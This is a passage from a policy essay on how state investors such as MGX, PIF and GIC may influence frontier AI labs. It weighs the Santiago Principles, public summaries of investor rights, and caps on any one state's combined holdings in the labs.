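In 2008 a group of sovereign funds responded to these concerns by agreeing on the 24 Santiago Principles, with help from the International Monetary Fund. QIA uses these principles for its self-assessment. A fund that follows them should aim for financial returns, publish its general approach to voting, and not seek inside information or improper influence through its government. Earlier that year, Abu Dhabi and Singapore agreed with the US Treasury that their funds would invest only on commercial grounds.

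The principles have made some funds more open, and they are easy to follow. But each fund assesses its own compliance, and nobody punishes a fund for breaking them. They also allow a fund to pursue goals other than profit if it says so publicly, so PIF could follow them while openly looking for technology to bring to Saudi Arabia. They don't cover ordinary state-owned companies, so HUMAIN probably falls outside them.

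Publishing the agreements between labs and state investors would be a better check on passivity than relying on the investors' promises. For each state investor, a lab could publish a short statement covering the investor's votes, any observer, the information it receives, and its vetoes. The statement should also list the lab's contracts with other companies that belong to the same government. OpenAI's statement on MGX would then show MGX's shares next to OpenAI's agreements with Mubadala and G42, so readers could compare the dates.

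The labs could fairly object to publishing full contracts, because prices and capacity plans could help their competitors. A summary of rights would reveal much less, and it might help a lab whose side letters take rights away from the investor. It would also be useful to know if a state investor insisted on keeping even a summary secret.

No such statement would reveal an unwritten understanding, and the soft power that Amodei described in his memo came from the hope of money in later rounds. A lab could reduce that influence a little by recording investors' requests about its products and policies and reporting them to its independent directors. At Anthropic, these could be the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses. This would depend on managers writing down conversations that they might be reluctant to record.

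### A cap on one state's holdings

A government could also limit how much of the frontier labs any one foreign state may own. US law already sets similar limits in other industries. For example, foreigners may hold no more than 25% of the votes in an American airline. A cap for labs would have to add together the stakes of every investor that a state controls. For Abu Dhabi, that means at least MGX and Mubadala, and perhaps companies such as International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

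CFIUS already counts repeated investment in one sensitive sector as a possible risk, but it can consider this only when a deal falls within its jurisdiction. If MGX buys 1% of each of three labs with no special rights, CFIUS can't review any of the purchases, so it can't consider them together.

Choosing the number is difficult. A cap of 5% per lab would probably affect no sovereign investor today, though it would stop one from building a larger stake when share prices are low. A cap of 1% would force MGX to sell some of its Anthropic shares and leave GIC almost no room to buy more. The $10 billion that OpenAI discussed with UAE funds would fit under a 1% cap by itself, but Abu Dhabi's existing shares might already reach that cap.

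Congress could instead bar a state from owning significant stakes in more than one lab, so that the state can't collect private information from several competitors. That might backfire, because a fund with shares in only one lab has a strong reason to help that lab against its rivals.

Capping a government's stake also won't do much to limit its influence if that influence comes mainly from other things it can offer. For example, HUMAIN could sell all its SpaceX shares to meet a cap and still be xAI's landlord in Saudi Arabia.
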